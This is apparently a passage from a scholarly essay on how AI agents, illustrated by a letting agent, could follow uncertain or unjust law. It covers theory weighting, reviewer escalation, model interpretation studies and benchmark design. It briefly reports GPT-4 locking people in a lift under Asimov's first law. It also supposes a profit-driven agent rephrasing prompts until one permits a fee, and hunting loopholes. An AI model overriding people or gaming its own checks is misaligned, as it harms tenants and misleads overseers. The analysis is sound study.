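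A slower problem is that courts rule only on disputes brought to them. If every letting agent leaves out the late fee because a court would probably reject it, no court will consider it, and the agents will keep relying on an untested forecast. An outdated precedent could likewise go unchallenged if everyone predicts that the highest court will follow it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

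### What the theories agree on

A designer could instead name several theories and let the agent act on what they have in common. Two clauses suggest themselves:

Under a strict rule, an AI system does an act only if every theory on the list permits it. Under a lenient rule, the system refuses an act only if every theory on the list forbids it.

Suppose the list contains exclusive positivism, inclusive positivism and interpretivism. All three permit the agent to order yellow paint and forbid it to lie about a broken boiler, so under either clause it orders the paint and refuses to lie.

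When at least one theory permits an act and at least one forbids it, an agent under the strict clause refuses because not every theory permits the act. An agent under the lenient clause goes ahead because not every theory forbids it. The two clauses therefore give opposite instructions in every contested case, however many theories are on the list.

The strict and lenient clauses can give different results even when the theories agree. If all three theories classed an act as legally unsettled, none would permit or forbid it. The agent would again refuse under the strict clause and act under the lenient one. The clauses also give different results for the late fee, because exclusive positivism leaves it unsettled and interpretivism forbids it.

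So the designer has to choose a default, because what the theories agree on doesn't settle it. Lawyers usually presume that people may do what no norm forbids, which supports the lenient clause. The strict clause is easier to defend where a mistake would be hard to undo and would harm someone who never agreed to the risk. She might use the strict clause for evictions and the lenient one for paint. People with any theory of law could accept those reasons, since they concern harm and reversibility.

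The strict clause can also leave the agent with no permitted option when the law requires action. Suppose that under one theory the law requires the agent to refund a former tenant's deposit today, while under another it requires the agent to hold the money for the tenant's creditors. Either choice would break the law under one of the theories, so the clause forbids both. The agent needs a tie-break for such cases.

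Both clauses depend heavily on which theories are on the list. Adding a theory can only make the strict agent refuse more often and the lenient agent refuse less often. For example, very few people would believe a theory on which only a written constitution is law, but if it were on the list, a lenient agent could lie about the boiler, because the constitution contains nothing about boilers. The designer has to exclude such implausible theories, and once she is judging plausibility, she may want to record how plausible she finds each theory.

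### Weights for the theories

> Give each theory the weight stated below. Estimate the chance that each theory forbids the act. Refuse if the weighted average is above the threshold.

Suppose the designer gives exclusive positivism a credence of 0.5, meaning that she thinks it 50 per cent likely to be true, inclusive positivism 0.3 and interpretivism 0.2. The agent considers the late fee. If exclusive positivism is true, it puts the chance that the fee is illegal at 0.1, in case it has missed a ruling. If inclusive positivism is true, the chance is 0.6, because the state's officials probably treat "unconscionable" as a real moral test. If interpretivism is true, it is 0.8. The overall chance of illegality is:

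(0.5 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.16 = 0.39

The fee is more likely legal than not, but the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. Suppose charging an illegal fee has a cost of 10, and refusing a legal one has a cost of 2. Then the expected cost of charging the fee is 0.39 × 10 = 3.9, and the expected cost of refusing is 0.61 × 2 = 1.22, so the agent should refuse. The threshold is the probability *p* at which the two expected costs are equal:

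10*p* = 2(1 − *p*), so *p* = 2/12 = 1/6

An agent that followed the designer's favourite theory would use the figure of 0.1, which is below 1/6, and would charge the fee. Cox (2023), in *The Uncertain Judge*, argues that this approach is a mistake for a judge in a similar position, who knows the facts and the law but doubts her own view of how to decide cases. The judge would be ignoring her evidence for the other views and what they imply about the stakes. If an option is only slightly wrong on the theory she thinks 90 per cent likely, but the alternative is a grave injustice on a theory she thinks 10 per cent likely, she has some reason to choose the first option.

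Cox works through *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected racially segregated schools. To do this it had to abandon *Plessy v. Ferguson*, an 1896 decision that allowed "separate but equal" facilities. She imagines a judge, Diomedes, who thinks it 70 per cent likely that judges should follow the original understanding of the Constitution. He gives 20 per cent to a theory on which constitutional law develops case by case and 10 per cent to natural law. He then scores each option by how right it would be under each theory:

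| Option | Original understanding (0.7) | Case-by-case development (0.2) | Natural law (0.1) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon *Plessy* | 3 | 8 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Follow *Plessy* | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4.6 |

Diomedes votes to abandon *Plessy*, against his favourite theory. Cox counts this as a success but does not defend the method as a full solution. Her footnote shows that the result is fragile. If following *Plessy* scored 7 instead of 6 under the original understanding, its total would rise to 5.3 and Diomedes would vote to keep segregation.

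The late fee result is less sensitive to the weights, but it is sensitive to the costs. If the two other theories kept their relative weights, the designer would have to raise the weight of exclusive positivism to about 0.89 before the agent charged the fee. With the original weights, lowering the cost of an illegal fee from 10 to 3 reduces the expected cost of charging to 1.17, just below the cost of refusing. In this example, the agent's choice depends more on how bad the designer thinks the mistakes are than on which theory of law she favors.

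Cox compares the scores within one theory to temperatures, because they show how large one difference is relative to another. But scores from two theories can be added only if the theories share a scale, which they may not. Philosophers call this further difficulty the problem of intertheoretic comparison. Some duty-based theories may not even recognise degrees of wrongness.

The designer of a letting agent has an easier task than Cox's judge, because a theory of law only determines whether an act is legal, whereas a theory of how judges should decide cases ranks the options. The designer can therefore set the weights of 10 and 2 herself, by considering what a mistake would do to the tenant and the landlord, and use them under every theory. The weights will then reflect her values or her employer's. An interpretivist may also object that breaching a community's deepest principles is worse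 than breaching a technical rule, and that a flat weight of 10 ignores this.

For cases with no common scale, Cox thinks the most promising proposal so far is one by the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. They would use the Borda count, a form of ranked voting in which options get more points the higher each theory ranks them. Suppose the agent can charge a late fee of $300, a fee of $30 or nothing, and ranks legal options by income. Under exclusive positivism, it ranks them in that order. Under the other two theories, it ranks $30 first, nothing second and $300 last. If first place earns 2 points and second place 1, and the designer multiplies the points by her weights, $300 gets 1.0, $30 gets 1.5 and nothing gets 0.5, so the agent charges $30.

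The designer still needs a way to set the weights. She could use her own credences, but then tenants would be subject to one person's guesses about philosophy. She could poll legal philosophers, but the share who accept a theory is not the probability that it is true. The result also depends on how she divides the theories, since interpretivism counts twice if she lists two versions of it and gives every entry equal weight. She may be unsure whether weighting is the right method at all, which threatens an infinite regress. Cox replies that the same regress arises for ordinary decisions under risk, where people still find it worthwhile to improve their methods.

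Another problem arises if the agent settles each legal issue separately. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, takes up a paradox that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described for courts with several judges, and suggests that it can affect a single judge who is torn between three approaches. An agent could face it as well. Suppose a landlord may bill a tenant who left early only if a 1911 decision is still law and the tenant validly waived her right to notice:

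| Theory | Is the 1911 decision still law? | Is the waiver valid? | May the agent send the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive positivism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inclusive positivism | Yes | No, it fails a moral test that officials have adopted | No |
| Interpretivism | No, it was a mistake | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the weights are equal, an agent that takes a majority on each issue will send the bill, while an agent that takes a majority on the result will not. The designer should probably apply the weights to the result, because the tenant is affected only by the result. But the agent will then be unable to give a coherent legal argument for its decision.

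Weighting often makes explanations harder. If the landlord asks which law forbids the $300 fee, a truthful answer is that perhaps none does, and that the agent refused because of a 39 per cent risk. Cox argues that human judges who respond rationally to this kind of uncertainty have the same problem, since their published reasons will generally not match their actual ones. She also warns that building a machine usually means fixing its objective in advance, which can leave no room for doubt about whether the objective is right. Weights leave some room for that doubt if someone can revise them.

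### Stopping to ask

> If you cannot tell whether an act is lawful, do not do it yet. Send the question, with all the relevant facts, to the named reviewer, and follow the answer.

The reviewer could be the landlord's lawyer or a housing regulator. This clause is attractive because the agent doesn't have to resolve the uncertainty itself, and a person takes responsibility for the answer. A regulator may even have the power to settle the matter. A positivist could then say that the ruling had filled the gap, and an interpretivist could treat it as a new fact for her interpretation to take into account.

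The calculation about the late fee can also include the option of asking a reviewer. Suppose asking carries a loss of 1, on the same scale as before, and the reviewer always answers correctly. Going ahead has an expected loss of 10*p*, which exceeds 1 when *p* is above 0.1. Refusing has an expected loss of 2(1 − *p*), which exceeds 1 when *p* is below 0.5. The agent should therefore act when the chance of illegality is under 10 per cent, refuse when it is over 50 per cent, and ask in between, as it would at 39 per cent. If the reviewer sometimes made mistakes, the range in which asking is worthwhile would be narrower.

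The agent has to recognise its own uncertainty before it asks, which is difficult. An agent built on exclusive positivism would see nothing doubtful in the 179-day leases and would offer them without asking. The designer can reduce this problem by telling the agent to ask whenever any theory on a list would forbid the act, but this again requires a list of theories.

Reviewers also have limited time. If the agent makes 10,000 decisions a year, asks about 2 per cent of them and each question takes half an hour, reviewers must spend 100 hours a year answering. Some questions cannot wait, such as whether the law requires the landlord to repair the heating tonight. An agent that waits until morning has in effect chosen not to repair it tonight, so the clause still needs a default.

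It also matters who answers. The landlord's lawyer works for the landlord, and an agent with a strong incentive to raise the rent may describe the facts in whatever way is most likely to get permission. A public body would be more independent, but American federal courts do not answer hypothetical questions, and many regulators lack the staff to do so. Whoever answers will also have to settle the question about the unwritten principle that the designer avoided. That may still be an improvement, because the reviewer sees one set of facts and a mistake affects one lease instead of every lease the agent drafts.

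### Whose duties does the system copy?

Every clause so far assumes that an AI agent can break the law, but it is currently unclear how one could, because the law imposes duties on persons and an AI agent is not a person. O'Keefe (2025) calls this the law-grounding problem in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*. He and Ketan Ramakrishnan compare telling an AI to follow the law with telling cows to follow it.

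He describes two solutions. Under the Actual Approach, which he prefers at least in some settings, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents. Under the Fictive Approach, an AI agent breaks the law if a human would have broken it by doing the same thing. People already reason this way about immunity. Nobody can prosecute the King of England, but lawyers can still ask whether his act would be lawful if he were not immune.

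American lawmakers have used the fiction too. Kolt and colleagues quote the phrase "if … committed by a human" from California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both Acts use it to define a danger that developers must manage, and they give the model itself no duties. The crimes they name (murder, assault, extortion and theft) count as crimes under every theory of law, so the wording avoids the contested cases.

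A general specification needs to describe the imaginary human more fully, because some legal duties depend on a person's job, licence or relationship to someone else. If a state requires licensed letting agents to disclose known defects but requires less of private landlords, "as if human" does not determine which rule the software should follow. Similarly, if a statute exempts landlords with fewer than five flats from a notice rule, and the software works for 3,000 such landlords, it is unclear whether it should count one landlord's flats or all of them.

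Other lawmakers have tried to be more exact. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would hold certain developers liable for some harms when a model did something that would be a tort or crime if "an adult human of sound mind" had done it. This specifies the imaginary person's mental capacity but not her occupation. They also cite a 2024 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defined lawlessness by the duties of "similarly situated persons". That wording is better for a letting agent because it takes the role into account. A designer could be more specific still by writing "as if you were a licensed letting agent employed by this landlord".

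O'Keefe's main objection to the fiction is that AI agents may soon act in ways that no human can. An agent might copy itself, delegate work to its copies, deal with hundreds of people at once and erase its own memory. There may be no sensible answer to whether a human who did this would have broken the law. He adds that the fiction cannot handle laws written only for AI systems, since a human could not violate them. It also fits badly with the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit, because that rule requires an actual wrong and the fiction supplies only an imaginary breach.

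These objections are stronger against a court's use of the fiction than against a designer's. A designer can add a sentence telling the agent to obey any rule that addresses AI systems directly, and she doesn't need the agent to commit real wrongs to train it. The objection about copies and memory does apply to her, so she will need special rules for conduct with no human equivalent. But until a legislature gives AI agents duties, the fiction is the only one of the two approaches she can use.

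Giving duties to something that is not a legal person would have some precedent in existing law. Hernandez Delgado points to Spanish entities without legal personality, such as investment funds and associations of flat owners, and to authorised unit trusts in the United Kingdom. These arrangements have their own tax identity and separate assets, and a claimant or regulator can proceed against them, in the British case through a manager or trustee. Her examples suggest that lawmakers could attach duties and penalties to an AI agent in a similar way. But humans run the funds and trusts and make sure they comply, whereas an AI agent would have to work out its duties for itself.

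Joseph Raz's account of detached statements helps explain what an agent is doing when it follows duties that are not its own. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he imagines telling a vegetarian friend at dinner that he should not eat a dish because it contains meat. The speaker is reporting what his friend should do from a vegetarian's point of view, and need not be a vegetarian himself or think that anyone has a reason to avoid meat. Raz thinks that lawyers and law teachers often talk about legal duties in this way, without endorsing the law they describe.

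A specification can use the same device. The AI agent works out that, from the point of view of the state's law, a human letting agent must not lie about the heating. This is a detached statement, so it doesn't commit the AI agent or its developer to believing that the law is just or that the software has a duty to obey it. A separate instruction from the developer then tells the AI agent to act as the law would require that human to act.

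Reporting from a point of view without endorsing it is straightforward when everyone agrees on what that point of view contains. Raz's speaker knows what vegetarians reject, but he wouldn't know what to say about oysters if two vegetarians disagreed about them. If exclusive positivism is true, an agent can report whether the late fee is legal without taking a moral position. If interpretivism is true, the agent would have to make some moral judgements of its own to conclude that the fee is illegal, though it could still report that conclusion without endorsing the law as a whole.

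## How do current models interpret legal norms, and can training favour one theory?

A model's training affects how it applies a clause that refers it to the law, however the designer words that clause. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo compares this with judging. A judge looks for patterns in past decisions and extends them to a new case, and a language model does something similar with the text it learned from. When the past supports several answers, a judge turns to justice, policy or principle, while developers use further training to steer a model towards the answers they want. Caputo compares one such method, Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, to Dworkin's interpretivism, and another, training on cases, to Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy.

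### Training on principles

In Constitutional AI, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes it, people first write a list of principles, called a constitution. The developers then collect responses to harmful requests from a model that complies with them. A copy of the model criticises each response in light of one randomly chosen principle, and the original model rewrites the response. The two models repeat this several times with new principles. The developers then train a new model on the rewritten responses and some ordinary helpful ones.

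In a second phase, the new model produces pairs of responses, and a model acting as judge picks the response in each pair that better follows a randomly chosen principle. The developers use these choices for reinforcement learning, which makes the preferred kind of response more likely.

Suppose the letting agent's developer includes the principle "Choose the lease that treats tenants more fairly." The judging model compares a draft that has a $300 late fee with one that has a $30 fee, and picks the second. After thousands of such comparisons, the agent should tend to draft leases with low fees, even though nobody gave it a rule about fees.

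Constitutional AI resembles Dworkin's theory in relying on broad principles that someone has to apply to cases nobody foresaw. But Dworkin's judge looks for the principles that best fit and justify her community's practice, while a developer can write any principles she likes. The judge's principles must also form a coherent set. Constitutional AI applies its principles one at a time, and He and colleagues point out that some of them conflict, such as the principles of being as helpful as possible to the user and of reducing risks to humanity.

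A positivist could just as easily say that the method fits their theory. A principle belongs to the constitution because the developer put it there, which is a social fact. Where the principle's wording leaves the answer open, the judging model makes a choice, as Hart thought judges do. Caputo's comparison therefore works better for describing the kind of norm involved than for explaining what gives the norm its standing.

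### Training on cases

In his earlier paper on rules and cases, Caputo sketches but does not test a way to train a model with examples. A user chooses an abstract principle, such as fairness, and a language model generates cases to which it might apply. The user marks the applications that match her understanding of the principle. Researchers then look for cases that users decided the same way despite choosing different principles, and train the model on those decisions. Caputo contrasts this with earlier work by Feng and colleagues, in which experts modify a set of starting cases.

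For the letting agent, one person might choose "keep agreements" and another "protect people who cannot afford a lawyer". Both might still accept a $30 late fee and reject a $600 one. This would be what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement, and the agent could use the two decisions as fixed points when it considers a $300 fee.

The comparison with Sunstein is weaker when the agent has to draw the analogy. The two decisions give no principle for telling whether $300 is more like $30 or more like $600, and the agent might rely on an irrelevant detail, such as the length of the lease. Precedents also come from courts that have authority over the parties and have heard both sides, whereas an example marked by a user carries only the weight the developer gives it. Caputo recognises that someone has to decide how much each decision counts against the others. He also worries that a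 model asked for examples will mostly produce typical ones, so users would decide many easy cases and few of the borderline ones where the agent needs guidance.

### How models read ambiguous rules

He and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, but a couple who seemed unaware of this insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. The wording of the law allows this decision, but it can also be read to forbid it, on the grounds that locking people in a lift harms them.

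To find out how often models read rules differently, He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." They asked five open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with the rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about recognising a right to universal equality, this happened in over 85 per cent of conversations.

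They measured disagreement by its entropy. If a share *p* of the interpreters thinks that a response complies, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 when all interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. Among five models, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

He and colleagues then tested whether a shared method of interpretation would make the models agree more. They wrote 12 strategies based on American legal practice, including a narrow one that resembles textualism and a broad one that resembles purposivism. For each of the five most disputed rules, they gave all the models the same strategy and had them judge 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was highest, or close to highest, when the models received no strategy. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few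 did with a rule about wanting solely to benefit humanity.

Without instructions on how to read a rule, all five models favoured the broad reading on average. But most of them read a few rules narrowly, including one against harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions. A designer who doesn't specify a method of interpretation therefore doesn't get literal readings by default, and how broadly a model reads may vary from clause to clause.

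He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules. One Qwen model judged conversations under each of the 12 strategies, while a smaller one proposed new wordings. In one version, the smaller model made ten suggestions per round, and the researchers' program kept the one that caused the least disagreement. The other used reinforcement learning to reward agreement and penalise large changes to the text. Both versions reduced disagreement in conversations not used in the rewriting.

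| Original rule | Revised rule | Average entropy before | Average entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other listed rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

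Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change of meaning in the revisions that He and colleagues selected. The revision on torture nonetheless seems to replace a duty to speak against torture with a duty not to support it. A cake recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule but clearly satisfies the new one. He and colleagues accept that their procedure improves consistency but does not ensure that the new rule is what its maker intended.

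Developers may rewrite their own principles in this way, but they have no authority to rewrite a statute. Adding either "including successive short leases" or "excluding successive short leases" to the rent cap would end the disagreement about the 179-day leases. A procedure that rewarded only agreement would reward both additions equally, although the choice between them would decide whether the landlord could raise the rent by 15 per cent.

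### Asking a model what words ordinarily mean

American judges often try to read a statute or contract as an ordinary speaker of English would. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". The court had to decide whether a contractor's insurance for landscaping work covered a claim about an in-ground trampoline he had installed. Newsom reasoned that language models might be able to predict how people use a word because they learn from writing as varied as doctoral dissertations and gossip magazines.

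An AI agent that has to apply a statute on "unconscionable" lease terms would find it useful to know how people use that word. An exclusive positivist can treat uniform usage as a social fact that settles some cases, and an interpretivist may have moral reasons to give weight to what the public would understand. Both would need the model to report usage accurately.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 imaginary insurance disputes. They asked each model about each dispute in nine ways, for example by putting "no" before "yes", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the policy covered the loss. All nine answers pointed to the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

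That figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some of the questions contained double negatives that would also confuse people. GPT-4, the most capable model in the experiment, reached the same verdict under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But three of the smaller or less trained models gave the same answer to every dispute, even when Purushothama and colleagues asked the simplest question.

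They also compared the models' answers with those of more than 1,300 American English speakers, about 30 for each dispute. GPT-4's answers were the closest to theirs. Its probabilities accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how many people thought the loss was covered (R² = 0.60), and they predicted the majority's answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always answering "covered". In one case that GPT-4 got wrong, a sculptor filled her bath with paint, which leaked when the bath cracked. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17 per cent of people thought the policy applied.

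Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly models with little training beyond the initial stage, because Newsom's argument was about the amount of text that models learn from. Their results are good evidence against that argument but weaker evidence about recent systems, which developers train much more heavily to reason and follow instructions.

Instability also makes abuse possible. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, 2025) found that very small changes in a prompt, which a judge might make without noticing, could reverse a chatbot's answer. They advise judges not to ask chatbots directly what a legal text means, but to use them to look for arguments the judge has missed. An AI agent that consults a model about its own lease terms has a stronger motive than most judges to keep rephrasing the question. If the landlord has told it to earn as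 much as possible, it could try several wordings and act on the one that allowed the fee. A designer could prevent this by fixing the wordings in advance and requiring the agent to use all of them.

### Precedent and sympathy

Other researchers have given models whole cases to decide. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated Spamann and Klöhn's experiment on federal judges and law students, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The case was an appeal in a war crimes trial, and its versions differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The students had shown the same pattern, and the judges had shown the opposite.

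Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it decides by legal rules and precedents and ignores other considerations. They tried to make it decide more like the judges by telling it to consider sympathy and, separately, to predict how a panel of judges would rule. They report this in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and they lightly edited. GPT-4o sometimes mentioned the defendant's sympathetic qualities but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

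Posner and Saran obtained a similar result with a newer model, GPT-5, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). The case concerned a passenger injured in a traffic accident while a friend was driving, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* The court had to decide which state's law governed the claim. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might select the state where the accident happened, while a standard might call for the state with the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 answered correctly every time. The 61 federal judges who decided the same case were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture Posner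 gave in April 2026.

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The human participants balanced legal rules against justice in the particular case. The models mostly ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded legal rules when told to do justice. Asking a model to predict a judge's decision, or to consider sympathy for a party, made it somewhat less rigid, but still much more rigid than the human participants.

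These findings are a problem for a specification that tells an agent to do what a court would allow. The agent needs to predict how real judges will rule, but the models in these experiments predicted rulings that followed the rules more closely than real judges do. Posner suggests in his lecture that models learn the "official story" of law, because judicial opinions give formal reasons and leave out whatever else influenced the judge. An agent that manages lettings might therefore predict that a court would uphold a harsh lease term against a tenant recovering from surgery, when a real judge would find a way to help her.

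The formalism may also be limited to cases with clear legal materials. He and colleagues found that models tended to read vague AI principles broadly, whereas Posner and Saran gave their models a case with legal materials that pointed to an answer. A model could follow clear precedents strictly and still read a phrase such as "threats to humanity" expansively when it has nothing else to apply. The studies also used different models, so a direct comparison would require giving the same models both kinds of task.

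### From a habit of deciding to a theory of law

Formalism is a way of deciding cases, and positivism does not require it, so a model's formalism does not show that the model is positivist. A positivist judge may have the legal power to depart from a precedent and think it right to do so for a sympathetic party.

The federal judges didn't act like interpretivists either when sympathy influenced them, because a defendant's likeable character would rarely bear on the principles that Dworkin wanted judges to apply. Dworkin's Hercules might follow the precedent in the war crimes case too, because treating like cases alike is one of the principles that give past decisions their force.

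Posner and Saran's experiments therefore cannot show which theory of law is true, or even which one a model's behaviour reflects, but they can help a designer predict what a model will do. Suppose a landlord manages his flats with a model that follows unreversed precedents without regard to fairness. It would probably bill the departed tenant for $9,600 under the 1911 decision, as exclusive positivism would permit. Knowing that the model follows precedent is less help in predicting how it would handle the $300 late fee, because no precedent covers it.

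Katz and Zamir's results are more relevant to the dispute between the theories. A model that treats "follow the law" and "do justice" as different tasks interprets the instructions as a positivist would expect. An interpretivist would say that following the law already involves some moral judgement, although she would not equate law with justice either. The models may simply have learned that a person who contrasts the two words wants them kept apart. The experiments measured decisions and reasons, so they do not show whether a model would call an unjust rule "law".

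More direct questions could separate the theories. Suppose a court refuses for the first time to enforce a $300 fee. A researcher could hold the court's order fixed and ask a model whether the law already forbade the fee a week earlier. An interpretivist would usually say yes, and an exclusive positivist would say the question had been unsettled. The researcher could also describe a cruel but properly enacted statute and ask separately whether it is valid law, whether a court would apply it and whether people should obey it. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment on a related dispute. Holmes thought a duty to keep a contract meant only that a person who broke it would have to pay damages, while others regard breaking a contract as a wrong.

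### Can training favour one theory?

Training can change how a model interprets a text, even when nobody intends it to. Purushothama and colleagues compared several models before and after instruction tuning, which is meant to make a model more useful by teaching it to respond to requests. On their simplest question, Google's Gemma 7B answered that the insurance policy covered the loss in 39 of the 138 disputes before this training and 131 afterwards. Meta's Llama 8B went from 80 to none.

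A developer could also favour one theory of law on purpose, although none of these experiments was designed to. If she had annotators label every unsettled lease term as permitted, the agent would learn to do what an exclusive positivist calls permitted or unsettled. If they labelled a term as forbidden whenever it violated the best principles behind the case law, the agent would learn to act more as an interpretivist would recommend. A developer using Constitutional AI could instead write the theory into a principle, such as "Treat as law only what a legislature has enacted or a court has decided."

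Either method might change what a model does without changing what it says about law, or the reverse. An agent could explain Raz's sources thesis accurately and still refuse to charge the late fee because other training taught it not to exploit tenants. Posner doubts that a model's stated reasons produced its decision. If he is right, a well-argued positivist memo is weak evidence that the agent will act on positivism, and a developer would have to test the agent's conduct and its explanations separately.

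The usual training text might even favour one theory in how a model talks about law and another in how it applies rules. Judges mostly write as though the law already contained the answer, even in hard cases. A model trained on their opinions could learn to talk like an interpretivist, saying that courts discover the law, and also learn to apply rules strictly.

### Who writes the correct answer?

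A legal compliance benchmark, which tests whether a model follows the law, needs an answer key. When Lawtee Blog reports that GPT-5 was 100 per cent accurate, it means that the model gave the answer Posner and Saran regarded as legally correct. Scoring answers this way is reasonable if a clear rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. A standard that selects the law of the state with the closest connection may also have an obvious answer on some facts, but where the connections are evenly balanced, some positivists would say there is no correct answer until a court chooses.

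Other researchers take their reference answers from groups of people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models with judges on criminal sentences. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the study uses the judges' average as its reference. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were. This is useful evidence of consistency, but the comparison would be a poor test of legal correctness if the judges held two opposed views. If half of them imposed two years and half imposed six, a model that always imposed four would score perfectly, even though no judge thought four years was right.

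A majority vote also loses information about how closely people were divided. In the insurance study, participants could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide". When Purushothama and colleagues calculate how often a model predicts the majority answer, a dispute that divided people 16 to 14 counts the same as one on which all 30 agreed. Their other main measure avoids this problem by using the percentage of people who thought the policy applied.

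Benchmark makers could instead drop the questions on which their annotators disagree. The remaining answers would be more reliable, and the score would show a buyer how well the agent handles settled law. But she would not learn how it handles the 179-day leases or the late fee, the terms that an agent looking for profitable loopholes is most likely to find.

Keeping a contested question and giving it a single label can do more harm than leaving it out. In the earlier example of a test with 480 settled questions, 20 contested ones and a pass mark of 95 per cent, suppose the makers label the conduct in all 20 contested questions as forbidden.

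| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Settled questions answered correctly | 470 of 480 (97.9%) | 456 of 480 (95.0%) |
| Contested acts the agent performs | 18 | 0 |
| Contested acts the agent refuses | 2 | 20 |
| Single score if the key forbids all contested acts | 472 of 500 (94.4%) | 476 of 500 (95.2%) |

Agent B passes and Agent A fails, even though B makes more than twice as many mistakes about settled law. This doesn't show in the single score because B earns 20 marks for matching the test's answer key on questions where competent lawyers disagree.

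### A test with separate results

A better test would report settled and contested questions separately. Its makers would specify the facts, the jurisdiction and the local courts' method of interpretation for each question. Several lawyers would independently work out the verdict under each theory from a published list. They would also record the source of any doubt, such as a vague word, conflicting precedents or a principle that no institution had announced.

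If nearly all the lawyers reached the same verdict under every theory, the question would count as settled and have a correct answer. The test's makers should define "nearly all", perhaps as nine lawyers out of ten, and publish the definition with the results. For contested questions, which would have no single correct answer, the test would report how often the agent went ahead, refused or asked for help, and which theories supported its choice. A regulator who preferred caution could look for an agent that usually asked for help, and a landlord could see how often the agent would take legal risks on his behalf.

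The makers should also ask each question in several wordings and run it more than once. An agent that refuses to charge the late fee in one wording and charges it in another has no stable policy on the fee, although an average might make it look moderately cautious. With only 20 contested questions, a few lucky answers could change the result, so the makers would want to include many more than the agent would meet in ordinary work. The extra questions would not distort the score on settled law, because the two results would remain separate.

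It also matters who runs the test, because a developer who writes the answer key for her own agent can make a contested question easy by choosing the answer the agent already gives. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* reports a proposal by the law professor Daniel Ho and his co-authors to let public bodies run such benchmarks if there is enough money, with America's National Institute of Standards and Technology as one candidate. A public body could keep some questions secret so that developers could not train on them, and publish the lawyers' disagreements after retiring the questions.

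## What should a system do when the law is unjust?

An AI agent could answer every question about settled law correctly and still do terrible things where the law requires them. A reader raised this objection to *Law-Following AI 3*, one of the 2022 blog posts in which Cullen O'Keefe first set out the idea. The reader wrote that a law-following system in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis because that was lawful. It would also have turned in any escaped slaves it encountered. O'Keefe agreed that the problem was tricky and said he had not had time to engage fully with the literature on when people may break the law.

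Much of the modern debate about wicked laws concerns a prosecution in West Germany after the Second World War.

### The grudge informer

In 1944 a German soldier home on leave criticised Hitler to his wife, who reported him because she wanted to be rid of him. Nazi statutes made such remarks a crime, and a military court sentenced him to death, but the army sent him to the front instead. In 1949 West German prosecutors charged the wife with unlawfully depriving him of his liberty, an offence under the criminal code of 1871. She replied that she had only reported a crime under the law then in force.

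Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and former German justice minister, had already suggested how a court could reject that defence. In 1946 he wrote that enacted law normally takes priority even when it is unjust, because people need legal certainty. But he argued that a statute has to give way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. He also argued that a statute is not law at all if its makers deliberately betrayed equality, which he thought was the core of justice. Lawyers call this Radbruch's formula. He blamed the positivist slogan "a law is a law" for leaving German lawyers defenceless against Nazi statutes.

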